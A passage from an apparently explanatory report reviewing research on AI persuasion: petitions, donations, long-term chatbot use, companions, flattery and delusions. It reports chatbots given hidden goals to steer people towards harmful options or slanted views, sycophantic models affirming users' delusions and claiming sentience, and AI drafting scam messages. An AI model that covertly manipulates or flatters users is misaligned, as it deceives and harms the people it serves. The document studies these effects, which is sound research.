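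Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants felt they had learned as much from them. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less so.

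### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from Appco, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid them £140 an hour. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

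Compared with a control group that had a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and AI raised it by about 21p. Most of AI's advantage came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13p more. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, which would be surprising if human warmth were the canvassers' main strength.

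Appco's donors had given an average of about £36 each of their own money. Giving away some of a £1 bonus that has just arrived is a much smaller sacrifice. The canvassers also had to type their requests, which was unfamiliar because they normally ask for money by talking to people.

### Months later, and outside the chat window

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. In the experiments on policy, 2,782 people answered the same questions 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between AI and the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither AI nor the canvassers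 had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave away.

If opinions on these issues have a standard deviation of 20 to 25 points, the remaining 1.9 points equal roughly 0.08 to 0.1 standard deviations. That is close to the effect of deep canvassing on views of immigration policy after three to six months. The topics and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but AI's lasting effect may be only slightly larger than that of deep canvassing, even though its initial effect is much larger.

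Everyone in the contest typed, which probably favoured AI. At 54 words in 95 seconds, the debaters produced about 34 words a minute, whereas people usually speak at around 150. In a spoken conversation, AI could not go much faster than that either, because the listener would have to keep up. The humans also could not paste in prepared answers or start typing until the other person had replied, which slowed them further. A campaign worker with a file of good answers would be faster. But studies cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that political messages on video are only slightly more persuasive than text, so seeing a human face may not add much.

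The listeners were paid volunteers who had agreed to have a conversation, and many took part several times. The persuaders were all strangers to them, so none could draw on the kind of relationship a friend or doctor has, which can make a message influential for reasons that have little to do with how many facts it contains. Beth Barnes's benchmark for AI persuasion was the influence of a charismatic and opinionated partner. Beating a champion debater in a 14-minute text chat is a different achievement, and not clearly a harder one.

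## From changed opinions to changed behaviour

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure answers on a scale, which people can change effortlessly. Voting, donating or giving up meat takes time, money or effort, and habits and other plans can get in the way.

### From intention to action

An intention is a decision to do something, such as exercising five times a week. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened some people's intentions and then compared their behaviour with other participants'. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If 50% of people intended to exercise regularly and 50% did so, effects of this size would raise the share who intended to exercise to about 75% and the share who did to about 64%.

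Even this may overstate how much intentions affect behaviour. The review included only experiments that succeeded in changing intentions, and some of the interventions may also have changed behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people how to do something.

Attitudes predict behaviour less well than intentions do. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports average correlations with later behaviour of 0.30 for attitudes and 0.42 for intentions, each based on more than 400 studies. Attitudes therefore account for about 9% of the differences in what people do. Strong attitudes predict behaviour better than weak ones, partly because they are more stable. People's feelings about an activity also predict behaviour better than their view of its benefits, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.19. Someone who finds running dreary may not start just because they learn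 that it protects the heart. This is a reason for caution about how much chatbots, which persuade mainly with facts, can change behaviour.

Some techniques aim to get people to act on their opinions and don't need to change what they think about the issue. An implementation intention is a concrete plan of when, where and how to act, such as "If I finish work by six on Thursday, I will vote on my way home." In commitment escalation, a persuader asks for increasingly specific commitments, from a shared value to a stated intention to an explicit pledge, so that acting seems consistent with what the person has already said.

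### Real petitions and small donations

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether chatbots could get people to act. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults in two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to sign it, with instructions not to reveal this aim. The conversations averaged about seven minutes. A control group instead chatted with AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

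Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition. To do so, they had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it, and submit the form. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only completed signatures.

The share of people who signed a petition was 12.8 percentage points higher with the persuasive chatbots than in the control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second. The second experiment used newer models, some different petitions and more strategies aimed at action, so it is hard to say what caused the increase. The new strategies cannot be the whole reason, because the instructions to give facts about the issue were used in both experiments and their effect also rose, from about 12 points to 16.

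The effects on other actions were more modest. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give some of it to the organisation. The chatbots raised the average gift by 8p. Participants could also earn money for the organisation by clicking up to 100 times. The chatbots added 2.3 clicks on average, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. When participants could redirect the money they had raised to another charity, the chatbots made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the organisation.

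Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with other randomised experiments on petitions, including some with doorstep canvassers, and found that their own effects were similar or often larger. But their participants had already agreed to take part, unlike people approached on a doorstep.

### Persuading and mobilising

In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, enough to take agreement from 50% to about 56%. Signing rose much more, so many of the extra signatures probably came from people whose opinions had hardly changed. Usually the opposite happens, and people change their opinions but not their behaviour.

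Political scientists distinguish persuading people who disagree from mobilising people who already agree. Suppose 600 people in a village support a petition and 400 do not. Without a campaign, 30% of the supporters and 5% of the others will sign it. A campaign that raises the supporters' signing rate to 50% gains 120 signatures without changing anyone's mind. A campaign that wins over 100 of the others gains 25, if the new supporters are as likely to sign as the old ones.

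The chatbots seem to have done some of both. They changed attitudes mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, and behaviour mostly among people who had. Strong supporters have little room to move up a seven-point scale, which could make the effect on their attitudes look smaller than it was, but Hackenburg and colleagues checked and found that this did not explain the difference.

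There was no clear link between how much a version of the chatbot changed attitudes and how many signatures it gained. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of instructions, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero.

The instruction to give facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes in the second experiment but the worst for gaining signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. Implementation intentions raised signing by 21.2 points and commitment escalation by 20.6. A version that could combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points.

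These correlations come from very few data points. With 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from roughly -0.5 to 0.5. With eight, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one from roughly -0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they gained, so there was little variation for attitudes to explain. A moderate relationship could therefore have gone unnoticed.

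A very strong relationship between learning and signing would probably have shown up, because there were enough versions to reveal one between learning and attitudes. In the first experiment, the versions from which people said they had learned most also changed attitudes most, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between learning and signing was -0.15. The second experiment gave almost the same two correlations. What people learned therefore does not seem to be what made them sign.

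The ease of signing is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Mild and passionate supporters can both fill in a short form, so making someone more passionate may not matter much. For a more demanding action, such as giving up a weekend to campaign, strength of feeling could matter far more, and the correlation with attitudes might reappear. Much of the effect may also have come simply from asking. Nobody spent seven minutes encouraging the control group to sign, and all eight strategies gained between 16 and 24 points. A third group that received a short, plain request would show how much the rest of the conversation added.

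Facts can still lead to action in other settings. In the donation contest with professional fundraisers, the AI that raised more money relied on facts about what a gift would achieve. Such facts give people a reason to think that their own contribution matters, unlike information about how serious a problem is.

### Chatbots with a hidden goal

Google DeepMind has tested whether its Gemini 3 Pro model can manipulate people into acting. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, but was told not to deceive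 them. The rest talked to a chatbot that had the same kind of goal and was told to use manipulative tactics.

Participants could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3, stake an extra bonus of about $1 on their investment strategy, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. They learned only afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements were fictional. The percentages below come from the paper's counts of participants. "Switched sides" refers only to people who had initially leaned the other way.

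| Outcome | Information cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
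| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy and finance, the chatbots changed far more opinions than actions. Only petition signing and staking the bonus rose by clearly more than chance would produce. The petition result partly reflects the change in opinions. Participants saw a petition that matched their final view, and the measure counted signatures for the side that the chatbot or cards had promoted. If the chatbot brought more people to that side, signatures for it would rise even if people were no more willing to sign.

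The comparison between topics is less certain. People seemed hardest to manipulate on health, but the health cards, which quoted supposed users of the supplements, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the chatbot repetitive and less helpful on health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards.

Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen a view they already leaned towards, but more likely to act. Like the petition experiments, this suggests that one outcome can't be reliably predicted from the other.

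In the policy studies, a chatbot instructed to manipulate people had almost the same effects on opinion and behaviour as one without those instructions. An AI judge found at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, perhaps because people disliked them or because the chatbots used them more on people who were resisting. The judge was unreliable in borderline cases, where it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time.

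Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) found much the same about tactics in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They asked 233 people to imagine they needed advice on a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or on a personal problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to GPT-4o, which was either neutral or secretly promoting a harmful option.

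On the personal problems, participants shifted to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant and 42.3% with the manipulative one. For purchases, these figures are 35.8% and 62.3% in the paper's abstract, but 28.3% and 61.4% in its results section. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of psychological tactics did not increase the shift. More than three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant still found it helpful.

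These differences are large, but nobody bought anything or faced the consequences of the advice. People judging unfamiliar products for an imaginary shopper have little reason to resist a confident assistant. They might check more carefully before spending their own money, although many people buy things with less advice than this.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 participants chose questions they might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4o. Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on AI, while others had a beneficial aim or none.

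Ratings moved by about 16 points on average. That figure counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief, a more useful measure, doubled when the chatbot had a harmful aim. Doubling the odds would, for example, raise the share who moved that way from 33% to 50%.

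Shen and colleagues also applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasive language to these conversations. Only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was only 0.14. Together with the DeepMind results, this suggests that a chatbot can steer people through what it recommends or leaves out, without using language that looks manipulative. But the study did not measure what people did next or whether the changes in belief lasted.

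### Fraud

Fraud shows that sustained messaging can lead people to hand over large sums of money. In romance-baiting scams, a stranger builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months, then steers the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports that victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Victims do not face the usual gap between opinion and action in the same way as someone who hears a good argument for a charity. They believe they are making money with the help of someone who cares about them, and if that were true, investing might seem sensible. The criminals also select their targets by contacting large numbers of people and soon dropping those who seem sceptical or have little money. The few who remain can therefore lose huge sums even if the messages have no effect on almost everyone who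 receives them.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and gaining their trust, mostly through scripted text messages. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for tasks such as translating and drafting messages.

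To test whether AI could take over the conversations, the researchers ran a week-long simulation with volunteers, mostly from a university community. Each volunteer exchanged friendly messages with two partners and believed both were human, but one was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the app the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the human recommended. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

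Those percentages correspond to about ten people and four people. Because the same volunteers received both requests, the strength of the evidence depends on how many installed both apps. A difference this large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance if all four who followed the human's advice also followed the AI's, but it could easily be chance if none of them did. The AI also recommended a different app from the human, a productivity app rather than a puzzle game, so some people may have preferred the app itself.

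The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and experienced criminals might have done better. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. Above all, installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The result suggests that an AI system can keep up a friendly relationship for a week and get some people to do a small favour, but it does not show how many would send money.

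The insiders had not seen AI run a whole scam. They said that senior staff took over to ask for large sums, and that trafficked workers still cost less than access to AI models.

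## Weeks and months of contact with AI

The scam simulation lasted a week, and most other experiments on AI persuasion have given each person a single conversation. But many people use the same chatbot every day for months. Beth Barnes expected an AI system's influence to grow with this kind of contact, while Hugo Mercier's account suggests that contact time alone adds little. Researchers have only recently begun to test the effect of prolonged contact, and most of their trials have lasted a month or less.

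### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users quickly noticed. A company could slant its chatbot more discreetly, and Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot to test what effect that would have.

Researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled in the study. The study's chatbot could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations, like its commercial rivals, and participants could import their preferences from an AI they already used. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the chatbot by doing paid tasks with it, such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

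In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

| Group | People | Chatbot for the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Secretly argued against the user's view | Unrelated topic |
| Single conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Openly argued against the user's view |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Unrelated topic |

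The arguments were about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. Most Americans have not thought much about it, so their opinions should be fairly easy to change. The subject also fits naturally into conversations about work and money. The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to raise it at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the user was already talking about something like jobs, taxes or automation. Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

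After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, only just distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points of support. Weekly surveys during the trial found no detectable effect at any point and no sign that one was building up.

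Much of the intended persuasion never took place. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it sometimes hedged instead of arguing for the intended side, especially when it was supposed to oppose the policy. On average, people in the stealth group had 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its side, so the trial tested eight weeks of access to the chatbot rather than eight weeks of sustained persuasion.

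After adjustment for the people who never received an argument, the effect on those who did is about 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The researchers also used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further. However, the trial could have missed a cumulative effect. If every persuasive conversation had added the same small amount, the two groups would have moved by about 0.05 and 0.02 standard deviations, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of 0.03.

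### A fairer comparison

The open conversation had an advantage because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, whereas someone in the stealth group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the same share lasted here, the effect of the open conversation would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, which would still be four times the average effect on the stealth group and twice the effect on those reached. Velez and his co-authors had planned to test this with another survey four weeks later, but they cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

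The effect of the hidden arguments also seems to have faded. Among people who had a conversation within a day of the final survey that offered an opening to bring up basic income, the effect on those reached was 0.14, compared with 0.09 among people who had one in the week before the survey. People chose when to have these conversations, so the groups may differ in other ways.

The hidden arguments were also much shorter. A typical one took up 54 words, compared with 212 words in the open conversation.

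An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. In July, before the basic income trial, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. In some conversations it had secret instructions to present social media as good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms, while in others it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

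| What people received | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Hidden arguments, average for everyone assigned | 0.03 |
| Hidden arguments, people reached | 0.07 |
| Hidden arguments, people reached who had an opening in the last day | 0.14 |
| Slanted answers about social media, measured while they were running | 0.17 |
| One open conversation, minutes later | 0.36 |
| One open conversation, a month later, if 40% of the effect lasts | 0.14 |

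A chatbot with a hidden slant can apparently persuade people who are already discussing the subject, but it is much less effective when it must bring the subject up itself. A company that wanted to influence users on a topic they often ask about, such as which phone to buy, would not face that problem.

The people who received the hidden arguments rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations respectively, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These effects are small but larger than the effect on attitudes to basic income. The group's trust in the chatbot and the number of messages they sent did not measurably change.

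A more aggressive company could mention its cause more often, argue for longer or train the model to persuade, but more users would probably notice. Velez and his co-authors tested one issue, basic income, with a deliberately restrained instruction, on people who knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Nobody in the trial had a second open conversation about basic income, so the study did not test weeks of open argument. The result is good evidence against the idea that a company could transform its users' politics by quietly adding one instruction to a popular chatbot.

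### Returning to the same chatbot

In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with one language model about the same subject (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics). The models had instructions to point out fallacies in people's arguments, and the website encouraged people to challenge the models in return. After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

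Participants' convictions changed little over the four weeks. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report that people who trusted AI more said they had changed their minds more, as did agreeable people, outgoing people and those who enjoy demanding mental work. This last group may have paid more attention to the arguments, so "susceptible" may not describe them well.

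The title claims more than the data can support. The study had no comparison group without AI conversations, and people who trust AI may be more likely to say it changed their minds, whether or not it did. The models were also not trying to persuade anyone of a particular position. People's convictions stayed stable, which suggests that four weeks of ordinary argument with a chatbot does little by itself to change them, but a determined persuader might achieve more.

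*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether a record of good answers makes an AI more persuasive by building trust. People answered a series of questions while an AI or human persuader tried to sway them. On the final question, AI persuaders with a helpful record won agreement more often than those with a mixed record, but not significantly more often than AI persuaders had on the first question, before they had any record. The paper's explanation is that people start with high trust in AI and lose it after bad answers, rather than gaining it from good ones.

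That would weaken Barnes's argument, since trust that starts high has little room to grow. However, the comparison has only 134 observations, and its best estimate is that a helpful record nearly doubled the odds of agreement, so a real increase could easily have gone undetected.

There is also some evidence that people defer to AI more over time. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people discussed possible fake news with an AI system over a month. Their rate of agreement with it rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while signs of independent thinking stayed at around 7%, and they did not get better at spotting false stories on their own. Agreeing more with a system that is usually right is sensible, but it becomes dangerous if the system later changes and its users have no other way to check what it tells them.

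Following people for longer does not always show whether an effect has lasted. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), 632 Americans either talked for about four minutes to GPT-3.5, which argued for legalising the sale of kidneys, or wrote down their own views. Eighteen weeks later, people who had talked to the chatbot were 0.32 points more favourable on a nine-point scale than at the start, while the comparison group had hardly changed.

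The thesis presents this as lasting persuasion because the change within the chatbot group was statistically significant. But the better test is the difference between the two groups, which was not significant at seven or 18 weeks. Only 350 people remained at 18 weeks, so it is unclear whether a brief conversation had a small lasting effect or none.

### What memory adds

Commercial chatbots increasingly remember what users tell them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had neither.

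People felt closer to the chatbot each day, by about 0.6 points in total on a scale where the average was 4.2. They also came to see it as more competent and grew more willing to follow its advice. These changes did not depend much on whether the chatbot had personal information about them. At first, people were less receptive to advice from the two personalised versions, perhaps because it felt intrusive for an unfamiliar chatbot to have so much information about them. Those versions also had different instructions, which may have contributed to the difference. The gap had narrowed by the fifth day.

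Memory did have some effects. The rate at which people revealed personal details rose faster with the version that remembered them. In a separate task afterwards, they also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but not more of its impossible ones.

More worryingly, by the end participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Those whose chatbot had a memory or knew nothing about them had become less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those whose chatbot had a questionnaire-based profile of them remained as comfortable with friends and experts as before. The study lasted only five days and had no group without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much of this change the conversations caused. If the effect is real and continues to grow, a chatbot could gain influence partly because its users consult other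 people less.

### Attachment to companions

Barnes thought a chatbot would be most influential as a friend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has run the largest trial of whether people become attached to a chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of their own and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half of the conversations were about personal matters and half about British politics.

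The warm versions were at first 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0 to 100 scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People got tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first.

Attachment did not decline in the same way. People who talked to warm versions felt 6 points sadder when the conversations ended, and their interest in having an AI companion in future was higher by a similar amount. Sadness rose over the month in every group, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, 44% took up an offer to say goodbye to the AI, although it took extra time. People were most attached to moderately warm versions. The institute's tests of 100 models suggest that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level of warmth.

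Kirk and her co-authors compare this pattern to the early stages of dependency, in which someone wants a thing more while enjoying it less. About 23% of participants showed the pattern, with roughly one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Most participants still saw their AI as closer to a tool than a friend.

The companions did not measurably improve mental health or social life. People who discussed personal matters for a month had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

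After a month with a warm version of the AI, people were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are actually conscious. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth made no detectable difference a month later. Repeated contact may be needed to change this belief, but the timing of the measurements could also explain the results. People in the month-long trial had talked to the AI recently, whereas a month had passed for the others, so a single conversation might also have changed their beliefs for a few days.

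The trial did not test whether people who are attached to an AI are easier to persuade about anything else, and Barnes's argument depends on that being true. In a fair test, the chatbot would argue for a policy to one group after a month of friendly conversation and to another group in their first conversation.

Observational findings are even weaker evidence of what AI use causes. In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and MIT, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers did not control how long people spent talking to it, so lonely people may have talked more.

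### Flattery

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. AI researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy". In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it praised almost anything users said. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions during training. The results from the companion trial suggest why this is a mistake, since people liked a warm model less after a month than their first impressions had indicated.

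In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People who received flattering advice were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

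In three 2025 experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that short conversations with a chatbot that flattered and agreed with people also made their political views more extreme and more certain. A chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect, but people liked it less and thought it more biased. The researchers concluded that one-sided facts made views more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. This fits the evidence that chatbots persuade mostly through information, even when it supports what someone already thinks.

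Someone who gets only agreement from a chatbot may not realise that it is biased. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch's *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), an experiment with 1,000 people, found that participants preferred models that shared their opinions and considered them more trustworthy. The hidden arguments about basic income always opposed the user's view, which may be one reason people noticed them. A company might find it easier to make its supporters more committed than to convert its opponents.

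Long conversations may make flattery worse. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked both sides of extended discussions and found that people's opinions barely moved while the model's position shifted more, bringing the two closer together. Both sides changed position less often as the discussions went on. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research with Penn State University in which memory and user profiles often made models more likely to agree with users or mirror their views over long conversations. Memory therefore seems to do little to help a chatbot change someone's mind, but it can make the chatbot less likely to correct them.

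### Delusions in long conversations

In the most alarming cases, people spend weeks talking with a chatbot that supports a false belief. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that endangered the world's computer security. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept assuring him that it was.

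Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later used tools that OpenAI had helped develop to analyse 200 of the chatbot's messages to Brooks. More than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special.

Jared Moore and colleagues (2026) examined a larger collection of logs, with 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Such claims, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. A chatbot's safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer, but these messages may also keep people talking.

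Logs like these can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion on a particular day, but not whether the person would have become ill anyway, because delusions also develop without chatbots, and someone in the early stages of psychosis or mania may talk to one for hours. Moore and his colleagues also selected people because they had come to harm, so their percentages describe how such cases unfold and can't be used to estimate how common they are.

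In early 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They found that fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming that someone was a victim of persecution. Users tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others.

OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025, when it had about 800 million weekly users:

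| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These numbers are large because ChatGPT has so many users. In any group of 800 million people, many will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and some will tell a chatbot. The table therefore shows how many people in distress a chatbot's answers could help or harm, but not how many people chatbots have made ill. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the true figures could be quite different.

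Settling the question would require assigning people at risk of psychosis to a chatbot that confirms their delusions, which would be unethical. The best causal evidence comes from the flattery experiments, which found a mild form of the same kind of effect over a few minutes. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's trials, Gausen (2025) described reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy beliefs as harms that are already emerging, but called the understanding of their causes "still quite immature". Chatbots have plausibly made some people's delusions much worse, but it is unknown how many people would have stayed well without using one.

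### Isolation without a group

A chatbot can offer constant approval, as a high-control group does, but it cannot stop its users from seeing their friends. Even so, people who spend 300 hours in three weeks talking to a chatbot have little time left for anyone else, and they may hide the conversations for fear of ridicule. They can end up talking mainly to the chatbot, even though nobody planned it.

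A group also teaches all its members the same doctrine and approves of those who accept it, whereas a flattering chatbot follows each user's ideas. One person comes to believe they have made a mathematical breakthrough, and another that the neighbours are plotting against them. Such beliefs can ruin lives without moving a whole population in any particular direction. A chatbot used to spread a single doctrine would have to disagree with most users at first, and would lose much of the appeal of flattery.

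A chatbot user can also get a second opinion much more easily than members of a closed group, who may have nobody safe to ask if they doubt its teachings. Brooks eventually described his discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him that the chance of it being real was close to zero. He then confronted ChatGPT, which admitted that the discovery was not real.

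## How much AI persuasion reaches people outside experiments

Researchers paid most of the people in these experiments to talk to a chatbot. Outside experiments, anyone who wants to use AI to persuade people has to get their attention first, unless those people already use the chatbot for something else. AI companies publish little about what their users discuss, and campaigns publish even less about how voters respond to their chatbots, so estimates of how many people AI persuasion reaches are rough.

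### Voters who consult chatbots

Some Americans used chatbots to prepare for the midterm elections in November 2026. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who asked AI to research their ballots and to decide who they should vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed a Californian who turned to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, after feeling overwhelmed by 61 candidates for one office.

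The best figures on how common this is come from Claude, which has far fewer users than ChatGPT. In the table, the figure for April and May comes from Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data that Anthropic released. The others come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Type of conversation | Share of US conversations with Claude |
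|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly about politics | 0.5% |
| One week before mid-October | Touching on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| The same week | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| The same week | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
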